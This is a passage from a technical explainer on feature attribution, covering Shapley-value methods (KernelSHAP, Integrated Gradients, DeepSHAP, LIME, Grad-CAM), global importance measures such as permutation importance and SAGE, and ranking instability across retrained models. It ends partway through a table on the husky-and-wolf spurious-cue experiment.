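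Filling the gap with generated content comes closest to conditional removal, because the replacement suits the rest of the picture. This can also preserve the cue being tested. When Picard and colleagues removed part of the snowy background in the husky example, the generator painted more snow. Removing the dog might also fill its place with snow and make the cue stronger. The replacement also depends on the user's prompt. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), one default prompt is "photorealistic natural background scene", which is reasonable for removing an animal but poor for testing whether the model relies on natural backgrounds.

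A common test of attribution methods replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's output falls. Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills for the replaced pixels and found that the choice of fill changed which methods came out best. They also found a trade-off, because the fills that removed more information produced images less like those the network had seen in training. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) likewise reports that switching from blur to an average colour reordered its ranking of methods, though the differences under the average colour were too uncertain to establish a new order. Shapley values for images depend on the same kind of replacement, though neither result measures them directly.

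As an alternative, Picard and colleagues generate a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's next-to-last layer. This gave a better trade-off than the usual fills, but because each network gets its own fill, scores are harder to compare between networks. An easier precaution is to repeat the calculation with several different fills, such as black, white and pieces of other photos. If the background scores highly with only one of them, the developer should look at the filled-in images before drawing any conclusion.

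### What a report of Shapley values must state

Sarpong and Commey want authors to publish the assumptions behind an attribution along with the scores. For Shapley values, a reader needs at least the following:

- the features that count as players, including how the authors divided an image into regions
- the output they explained, such as a probability or the raw total behind it
- the removal rule, with the estimation method if it is conditional
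- the reference input or reference data, how many examples the authors drew (another sample would give slightly different scores), and the model's average output on them
- for images, the exact fill, such as the width of the blur, or the generator and its prompt

The choice of reference data can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of default. If the bank compares this person with approved applicants, whose average prediction is 8%, the scores must add up to +12 percentage points, and they explain why the person looks risky. If it compares them with refused applicants, whose average is 30%, the scores for the same prediction must add up to −10 points and explain why the person looks relatively safe. A statement such as "the postcode added five points" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which group the bank used.

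## How are attributions computed for deep networks?

An exact Shapley value depends on every coalition of features, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. The photo with three parts had 8, but a photo divided into 30 regions has about 1.07 billion. If marginal removal uses 100 reference images, each coalition takes 100 runs of the network. At 1,000 runs a second, one explanation would take more than three years.

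Nobody knows an efficient way to compute exact Shapley values for neural networks in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, note that the calculation is #P-hard, which computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, count 24 algorithms that make the work manageable and sort them into two families. One family treats the model as a black box and estimates the scores from a random sample of coalitions. The other uses the model's internal structure, which is much faster but depends on assumptions about the model.

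### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Run the model on a reference input.
3. Switch the features one at a time, in that order, from the reference's values to the real ones, and run the model after each switch.
4. Credit each feature with the change in output when it was switched.
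5. Repeat with other orders and other references, then average each feature's credits.

With 30 regions, each order takes 31 runs of the network. The credits from a single order add up to the whole difference between the network's output and its reference output, so a small sample may divide the credit wrongly among the regions, but the total will still be correct. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

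Using each order together with its reverse often helps. In the wolf photo, the order snow, caption, animal gives the snow 0.40, the caption 0 and the animal 0.40. The reverse order gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20. The averages are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.30, which are the exact Shapley values, from only two of the six orders. This works because no more than two parts of that photo interact at once. Whichever of the two is added second gets the whole joint bonus, so averaging an order with its reverse gives each part half. When larger groups of parts interact, two orders are generally not enough.

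### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the estimation procedure in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, estimates all the scores at once by fitting a line to the model's outputs:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each one, keep its features and fill in the rest from the reference data.
3. Run the model on the filled-in inputs and average the outputs.
4. Find the set of scores whose sums best match these averages, using a weighted linear regression.

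For each coalition, the regression predicts the reference output plus the scores of the features in it. It must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, which guarantees completeness. Every other coalition T has the weight

$$w(T) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}$$

where the first term in the denominator is the number of coalitions of that size. With 30 regions, a coalition of one region has a weight of 1/30, about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. Most of that gap exists because there are 155 million coalitions of 15 to share the weight. Taken together, the coalitions of one region still count about eight times as much as all the coalitions of 15. The software can also draw coalitions in proportion to these weights and then treat all the drawn ones equally.

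Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on every coalition gives the exact Shapley values. The wolf photo has few enough coalitions to check this. Its six intermediate coalitions all have the same weight, and the scores 0.30, 0.45 and 0.05 fit them better than any others that add up to 0.80. The fit is imperfect because it leaves out the interactions. For example, it predicts 0.40 for the animal alone, but the classifier gives 0.30.

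Both procedures estimate Shapley values for the game defined by how missing features are filled in, usually marginal removal. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling feature orders to reach the same accuracy, but it can still need a great many. *FastSHAP* (2021) therefore trains a second network to produce the scores directly, which moves most of the computation into training and leaves little for each later explanation.

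Shapley values for decision trees can be computed without sampling because a tree has a short list of endpoints, or leaves, which a deep network lacks. An input that mixes an applicant's values with a reference's reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from the applicant and certain others from the reference. Each leaf is therefore a small game with a simple formula for its Shapley values, and the software can add these up over leaves, trees and references. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) describes the saving over KernelSHAP as exponential.

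### How LIME's weights differ

LIME also fits a weighted linear regression to altered copies of the input. For an image, Ribeiro and colleagues make each copy by keeping a random number of randomly chosen patches and greying out the rest. Each copy gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. The software first selects a limited number of patches, then fits scores only to those. In 2016, this took about ten minutes per image for Inception, a large image classifier of the time.

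LIME's weights keep falling as more of the picture is hidden. KernelSHAP's weights fall and then rise again, so a picture with one region left counts as much as a picture with one region missing. This difference can change the scores considerably. With a very narrow width and no limit on the number of patches, LIME would give the animal, snow and caption 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. These scores are the drops from hiding one part at a time, and they don't satisfy completeness. With a very large width and every coalition included once, LIME would give 0.30, 0.45 and 0.05. These scores match the Shapley values only because this photo has no interactions among three parts.

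LIME therefore does not generally estimate the Shapley value of the game its altered copies define. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the SHAP work, found that different reasonable weights did not give similar results. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two short stories, one about a sickness score and one about prize money. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method, but dividing credit is the task the Shapley value was designed for. A developer who wants to know what happens when one region disappears from an otherwise intact photo may reasonably prefer LIME's emphasis on nearby copies, since nearly empty pictures least resemble what the network has seen.

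### Gradients and saturation

Deep learning software can calculate the gradient of an output, meaning its slope with respect to every input, in one backward pass through the network. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, even for an image with millions of pixels. The slope for each pixel measures how the output would respond to a very small change in that pixel.

A plain gradient isn't a Shapley value, because it involves no reference and removes nothing. In a deep network it can also be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

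$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$$

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no credit, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call such an output saturated. The same thing can happen when a network's predicted probability that a photo shows a wolf is so close to 1 that slightly less snow would make no difference.

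Integrated Gradients, the method in the same paper, avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input r to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the software changes the reference into the image in small steps, averages each pixel's slope over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so x correctly gets a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas a single random order of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image would need 10,000 runs.

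The scores satisfy completeness, but they are calculated differently from Shapley values. The Shapley method adds features one at a time, each at its full value. Integrated Gradients increases all the features together, a little at a time, which economists know as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but the choice seems less arbitrary when the user has a particular question. Raising the second input slightly would not change the output, which supports a score of zero, but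 removing it would reduce the output to 0, which supports a share.

As with any single reference, features that already match it score zero, so a black reference gives no credit to a husky's black nose.

### Gradient SHAP

Gradient SHAP reduces the dependence on one reference by averaging Integrated Gradients over many. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\right]$$

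where r is a random example from the reference data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw needs only one gradient, taken at a random point on the line to a random reference. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average reference output, apart from sampling error.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced this average as expected gradients, partly so that developers could control a network's attributions while training it. Integrated Gradients would need hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step, but random draws spread the work across all of training.

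Despite its name, Gradient SHAP estimates an average of Aumann–Shapley values, not the ordinary Shapley values under marginal removal. The two agree for some models, including linear ones, but differ in the example with the smaller of two inputs, no matter how many samples are drawn. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) accordingly lists independent features and roughly linear behaviour between reference and input among the method's assumptions. The version it describes also adds random noise to the input, so users should report the amount of noise along with the references.

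### Passing scores back through the layers

A deep network computes in layers of small units, and each unit passes on a number called its activation. DeepSHAP runs the network on the input and on a reference, then calculates how much each unit's inputs contributed to the change in its activation. This calculation can be exact because a single unit is simple. DeepSHAP divides each contribution by the change in that input to get an average slope, then multiplies the slopes together from the output back to the features.

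The saturated function, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has three steps. As x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, an average slope of −1. The maximum falls from 1 to 0, an average slope of 1/2 relative to 1 − x. Subtracting the maximum from 1 has a slope of −1. Multiplying the three slopes gives 1/2, and multiplying that by the change of 2 in x gives x the correct score of 1.

When a network has several inputs, exact Shapley values for its parts do not always combine into exact Shapley values for the whole network. For example, two networks can both output the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One uses a unit that compares the inputs directly, and for the input (1, 3) DeepSHAP gives the correct Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2. The other calculates x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), and for the same input DeepSHAP gives 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this family of methods because it can explain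 two networks differently even when they always give the same output. Integrated Gradients gives such networks the same explanation.

DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley values of a game with one reference. The 2017 version used the average input as that reference, which for photographs would be a grey blur. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that averaging exact one-reference Shapley values over the reference data gives the Shapley values for marginal removal. Later versions of DeepSHAP average over the reference data too, which corrects the choice of reference but not the error from combining the values of the network's components.

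Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but without running the network on a reference. It divides the output score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each one supplied, then repeats this until it reaches the input. Different versions use different rules for the division. Lundberg and Lee describe it as equivalent to DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, with every reference activation set to zero. Often no real input would produce all-zero activations, because built-in constants keep some units active even for a black image. In the saturated function at x = 2, the output of 1 comes entirely from such a constant, so the basic rule gives x an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks of a common type without constants, one version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its plain gradient. In a linear model without a constant,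 this product is the Shapley value for an all-zero reference, but in deep networks it generally isn't a Shapley value.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map, usually from the last layer of an image network that still preserves position. That layer typically contains hundreds of small grids, each showing where some visual pattern appears. The method takes the gradient of the "wolf" score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photo. A 7-by-7 grid can show that the network responded to the lower part of the picture, but not which patch of snow it responded to.

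Grad-CAM does not estimate a Shapley value in general, and discarding the negative totals breaks completeness. The one exception is a network that averages each grid and combines the averages in a weighted sum. For such a network, the map before the negative totals are discarded gives the Shapley values of a game in which the cells are the players and a removed cell becomes zero. Even then, each cell has already combined information from a large area of the photo. Researchers use separate, direct tests of whether maps like these depend on what the network has learned.

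### More accurate estimates and guaranteed bounds

Recent estimators of ordinary Shapley values are more accurate for the same number of model runs. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why it helps to sample a coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. They prove that the scores depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for complementary coalitions. In the wolf photo, the model outputs 0.30 for the animal alone and 0.50 for the snow and caption together. Raising both outputs by 0.20 would leave their difference, and therefore all three scores, unchanged.

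Their method, OddSHAP, samples complementary pairs and uses a quickly trained set of decision trees to estimate which groups of features interact. It then fits a regression that includes those interactions but leaves out everything that cancels within a pair. They compared it with other estimators on eight models, explaining 30 predictions from each with roughly 100 sampled coalitions per feature. This table gives the mean squared errors, in hundred-thousandths, for four of the models. LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR combines fitted decision trees with a correction for their errors.

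| Model explained | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer, photos | 16 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Decision trees, breast tumours | 30 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Decision trees, health survey | 79 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across all eight models, but RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two that were neural networks. Results on trees may not carry over to networks. A rival method that ignores interactions among five or more features did better than OddSHAP on four of the six tree models, but its error on DistilBERT was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions are mostly negligible in the trees but still matter in the networks. The larger tests all used trees because exact scores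 are easy to calculate for them, so the accuracy of these estimators on networks with many features is less certain.

Verified SHAP can check some of those harder cases. It divides the coalitions into groups, such as those with the snow and those without it. For each group, it calculates a range that the output cannot leave, using techniques for proving facts about neural networks. These ranges give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every score. The method then splits the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats until the bounds are tight enough or meet at the exact value.

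Boetius and colleagues computed exact scores for networks trained on tabular data with up to 25 features, or about 34 million coalitions, in 316 seconds. The standard program for trying every coalition ran out of memory beyond 20 features. On a dataset with 60 features, Verified SHAP took 13 seconds to find every score to within 10% of the network's output, but could not get within 1% in ten minutes. It found no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer features.

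The method took 34 seconds to compute an exact explanation for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 regions, which has more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. It could skip most of them by proving that the output was the same across large groups. The task was probably unusually easy because the reference was all zeros (black), and much of a digit image is already black. The method would be able to skip far fewer coalitions for a colour photo with varied reference images.

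### The same model can give different explanations

An estimate can also change each time someone runs the software. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept a trained model and an applicant fixed and calculated the SHAP scores five times, with a new random set of 100 reference rows each time. They did this for every test case in four tabular datasets. These are some of the results for KernelSHAP and a neural network called FT-Transformer:

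| Dataset | Features | Two runs disagree on the top feature | Five runs do not all agree on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 16 | 4.4% of pairs | 8.1% of cases |
| Diabetes patients | 8 | 5.9% of pairs | 11.4% of cases |
| US borrowers ("Give Me Some Credit") | 10 | 42.9% of pairs | 67.7% of cases |

The borrower data have only 1,024 coalitions, and the software was allowed to use all of them, so the variation there probably came from the changing reference rows. The scores changed little, but several features had such similar scores that small changes reordered them.

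In one extreme case, the model gave a German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, current account and credit history highest. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The rankings for a typical applicant in the same dataset were more consistent, with three features in the top three in at least four runs. Still, a bank that sent each rejected applicant the result of a single run would sometimes give reasons that another run would not support, even when the model was confident.

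Using more reference data makes runs agree more often. For the borrowers, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 reference rows and 19% with 1,600. Replacing the data with 100 cluster centres, a common shortcut, made the runs agree much more closely, but often on a different answer from the one based on all the training data. For a decision tree trained on the same borrowers, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons using cluster centres and 6% using random rows. Fixing the software's random seed has a similar weakness, because it repeats one draw without making that draw more representative.

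Running the explanation several times and reporting the range of each score would be more informative, but it takes a lot of computing time. A single run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. Retraining the model can also change the scores, and repeated runs on one trained model do not capture that variation.

### Words and patches in large models

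Current language models process prompts of thousands of words, while Fumagalli and colleagues' text test used excerpts of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) and DistilBERT, a small model from 2019. The sampling methods can be used on larger models, but the computation required grows quickly with prompt length. At 100 coalitions per word, a prompt of 1,000 words needs 100,000 runs, each processing up to 1,000 words. If a provider charged $1 per million words, explaining one answer would cost about $100. Treating 20 paragraphs as the features would reduce this to 2,000 runs and about $2, but the scores could no longer identify a single misleading word.

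Images involve the same trade-off. The photo test divided each picture into only 16 squares, so a small watermark would share its score with everything else in its square. A grid of 14 by 14 squares would need about 20,000 runs at the same rate, which is manageable for a small classifier but would take a lot of compute for a vision-language model that also processes text. Smaller patches do not help with every cue. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no choice of patches would isolate it.

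Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however long the prompt is. This makes it practical to score every word, but only for someone with access to the model's internals, which companies often keep private. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the method blends these numbers with a reference, for which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a list of zeros. The blended points generally don't correspond to any word, so the network may respond to them in ways it never would to real text.

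Users of any method must also choose which output to explain, often the probability of the answer the model gave. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the prompt can affect the answer through that reasoning. Keeping the reasoning fixed leaves out this indirect effect, so a word that completely changed the model's approach might score close to zero. Generating new reasoning for every coalition would include the effect, but each run would take much longer, and random variation in the reasoning would add more noise to the scores.

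## How is a feature's importance to the whole model measured?

An attribution explains one prediction. To find which columns a loan model depends on most, a developer needs global importance, a score for each feature over a whole dataset. Four measures are common, and they can give completely different results for the same model. Depending on the measure, the score reflects how far a feature moves the output, how much it improves the model's accuracy, or how much information it carries about the label.

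### Shuffling a column

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model:

1. Measure the model's average loss on a dataset. The loss is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the label.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each row gets some other row's value for that feature.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and measure the loss again.

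The feature's score is the increase in loss:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(y, f(\tilde x_j, x_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(y, f(x))\bigr]$$

Here L is the loss, y the label, x̃ⱼ the shuffled feature and x₋ⱼ all the other features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mainly uses the ratio of the two losses, so a score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss and a score of 1 means that shuffling leaves it unchanged. It also pairs each row with the feature's value from every other row, instead of relying on one random shuffle.

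Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the label, but *xplainfi* (2026) points out that it also breaks its links with all the other features. Like marginal removal, it therefore tests the model on combinations that may never occur. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The label is random noise, x2 is a copy of x1, and the model is x1 − x2, which always outputs zero on real data. If all three variables have a variance of 1, shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 scores 2 although it is unrelated to the label. The score correctly shows that the model's formula responds to x1, but it would mislead anyone looking for features that predict the label.

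A conditional version of the method replaces each value with one that is likely given the rest of the row. Here it would always put the same value back, so x1 would score zero.

### Retraining without the feature

Another approach is to train the model again without the feature and see how much the loss rises. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". It never feeds a model impossible inputs, but measuring the importance of ten features requires training eleven models.

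Fisher and colleagues object that the result depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. It measures how much performance drops when the training procedure can use only the other features. If those contain the same information, the drop is zero, even if the original model used only the removed feature.

The choice of measure affects feature rankings on ordinary data too. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and humidity. Several features ranked among the six most important under both permutation importance and retraining, but in different orders.

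### Averaging SHAP values

Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over many predictions. It ignores their signs because otherwise a feature that raised half the predictions and lowered the other half might appear unimportant.

Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP scores depend on the model's predictions, not on the true labels. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value therefore measures how far the feature moves the output on average, whether or not that improves the predictions. Suppose a model outputs x, and x and the label are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The mean absolute SHAP value of x is 1, but its permutation importance is 0 because shuffling x doesn't make the predictions any less accurate.

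### SAGE

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) applies the Shapley value to the model's loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the payout of a coalition T as the amount by which knowing its features reduces the loss:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(y, \bar f_\varnothing)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(y, \bar f_T(x_T))\bigr]$$

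Here f̄_T is the model's output averaged over the removed features, and f̄_∅ is its average prediction. By completeness, the scores add up to the model's total improvement over always guessing that average. In the example with the useless model, the squared error is 2, while always guessing zero would give 1, so x gets a SAGE score of −1. A negative score is a sign that a feature is making the model's predictions worse, and Covert and colleagues suggest using SAGE to look for corrupted columns when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

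The main argument given for SAGE is that removing features one at a time miscounts joint effects. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads and 0 otherwise. Both coins together predict it perfectly, but one coin alone is no help. Retraining without one of the coins raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25, so each coin scores 0.25. The scores add up to 0.5, twice the reduction in error that the coins achieve together. SAGE divides that reduction equally and gives each coin 0.125.

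Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that LOCO is far simpler and faster to compute than Shapley values, which they think add little to it. That seems fair if the aim is to find out whether a feature can be dropped. In the coin example, neither coin can be dropped, and the retraining score of 0.25 shows this more directly than the Shapley half share does.

SAGE scores also depend on how the user removes features. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal. For the best possible classifier with cross-entropy loss, a feature's score is then a weighted average, over all sets of other features, of the information it adds about the label. Their software uses marginal removal because it is easier, and they acknowledge that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the data less. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*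 (2025) objects to conditional removal because it gives credit to unused features that are correlated with important ones. Most features then get some credit, which makes the list of important ones too long to be useful.

### Three perfect models with different rankings

A small example shows how far apart the measures can be. Let x1 be +1 or −1 with equal chance, which gives it a variance of 1. The label y equals x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. The models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 all predict y perfectly. Each cell gives the score of x1 and then the score of x2:

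| Measure | Model x1 | Model x2 | Model (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal removal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional removal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

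In the first model, shuffling x1 leaves half the predictions unchanged and makes the other half wrong by 2, so the average squared error is 2. In the third model, each feature has half the weight, so the errors are half as large and the squared errors are a quarter as large.

The first three rows describe the formula inside each model. The last three are the same for every model because they describe the information available in the data. Retraining gives zero for both features, since a model retrained without one can predict just as well from the remaining copy. A user can therefore drop either feature, but dropping both would leave nothing to predict with.

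These models all fit the test data equally well, and so do many others. Every model of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 predicts perfectly, and the permutation importance of x1 in it is 2w². In the model 11·x1 − 10·x2, which appeared earlier as a problem for marginal removal, x1 has a score of 242.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues report a range, from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has in any model of a chosen type that predicts nearly as well as a benchmark. If the highest value is small, a developer can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whereas a large lowest value means that every good model of that type relies on it. When w must lie between 0 and 1, the range for both x1 and x2 is 0 to 2, so a good model can omit either one. They could compute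 such ranges for some linear and related models, but left neural networks as an open problem.

### Why one ranking cannot suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They consider three things people might want from a ranking of features:

- It is faithful, so whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking does too.
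- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It orders every pair, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if two good models score some pair of features in opposite orders. To prove this, suppose feature x1 scores higher than x2 in one model and lower in another. A ranking without ties must put one above the other, say x1 above x2. Because the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model. But x2 scores higher in that model, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Ranking x2 above x1 instead would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model.

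Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. The proof assumes only that the two conflicting models exist. Its conclusion nearly restates that assumption, since one fixed list cannot match two lists that disagree. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix, calling this version "trivially impossible" and contrasting it with Arrow's deeper theorem about voting.

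Equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders if the features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs in a model that favours one feature gives a model that is just as accurate, with the two scores reversed. Correlation alone is not enough to cause this conflict. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, including age and length of credit history. One feature in each pair was clearly more important, and retraining never made the order within a pair unreliable.

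The paper's numerical predictions rely much more on assumptions. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, it derives that one of two features with correlation ρ will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's score. One assumption is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from such assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues describe these results as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems to overstate their accuracy for strongly correlated features.

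### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP. They called a dataset unstable if the order of any pair of correlated features differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

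The survey counted a dataset toward the 68% if it had even one unstable pair, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. It therefore does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Larger datasets also have more pairs, which probably explains part of their higher rate.

The top of the list can still be unstable. In a simulated lending test with five correlated income features, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of refused applicants. An auditor who checks a single model for discrimination could be misled in the same way.

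Permutation importance and an approximation of SAGE were less stable than SHAP on a breast cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features. SHAP was unstable for 41% of the pairs, permutation importance for 91% and the SAGE approximation for 92%.

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train many models, average their mean absolute SHAP scores, and report a tie when the gap between two features is small compared with its variation across models. In one synthetic test, averaging 25 models cut reversals to below 1%. Other results were less impressive:

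| Test | Single model | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Second synthetic test | 16–19% | 3–4% |
| Breast cancer, least stable pair | 45% | 30% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, bills from two neighbouring months | not reported | 16% |

The breast cancer pair, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98, had no reversals when the average covered 50 models. However, the test had only 50 models to draw from, so every average may have contained the same models. By the authors' formula, this pair would need about 120.

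### Is the instability a fault?

Some of the variation in feature rankings is estimation error. Hwang and colleagues found that even a fixed model's SHAP scores vary with the sample of reference data. Caraker and colleagues measured this error on the breast cancer data by explaining one neural network 20 times with different sets of 50 reference rows. The order was unstable for 11% of feature pairs, and for 4% when they used 200 rows. Across 20 separately trained networks, the order was unstable for 87% of pairs, so most of the variation came from real differences between the models.

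Those differences are worth reporting, but which ranking to use depends on what the user wants to explain. A company that runs the model x1 needs to know that its predictions will fail if the sensor behind x1 breaks. The single-model ranking shows this, while an average over models the company does not use would make x1 and x2 look equally critical. A scientist may instead want to know which of two proteins predicts a disease. If retraining reverses the proteins' order, the data are not enough to tell, and reporting a tie is more accurate.

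For the scientist, averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model may work better than averaging importance scores, as Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. Suppose two models each predict the label with an independent error of variance 1. The average of their losses is still 1, but the average of their predictions has a loss of 0.5. The models' errors affect importance scores based on loss, and averaging the scores afterwards doesn't remove those errors. Paillard and colleagues found that the combined model gave more accurate importance estimates on standard benchmarks and supported the approach with protein data from the UK Biobank, although the benefit varied between measures.

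The two procedures can also give different answers when every model predicts perfectly. Averaging the permutation scores of the models x1 and x2 gives 1 for each feature, but the permutation scores of the model that averages their predictions are 0.5 for each.

A simpler option is to score correlated features as a group. Shuffling x1 and x2 together, so that they stay equal, raises the squared error by 2 in all three models and in 11·x1 − 10·x2. The score is the same whichever of these models training produces, but it cannot show which of the two columns the model uses.

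## How have attributions exposed reliance on backgrounds and other spurious cues?

Feature rankings that change with retraining are a problem when every feature is plausible. Finding a fault is easier, because one high score on an irrelevant feature, such as snow, is enough to raise suspicion. The best-known test of whether people notice such scores is the husky and wolf experiment in the paper that introduced LIME.

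### The husky and the wolf

To build their bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran the photos through an early layer of Inception, a neural network already trained on a large photo collection, and fitted a simple linear classifier to that layer's outputs. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

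They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, classified as a husky, and a husky in snow, classified as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photos with LIME attributions and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or the background as a possible cue.

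| | Before attributions | After attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
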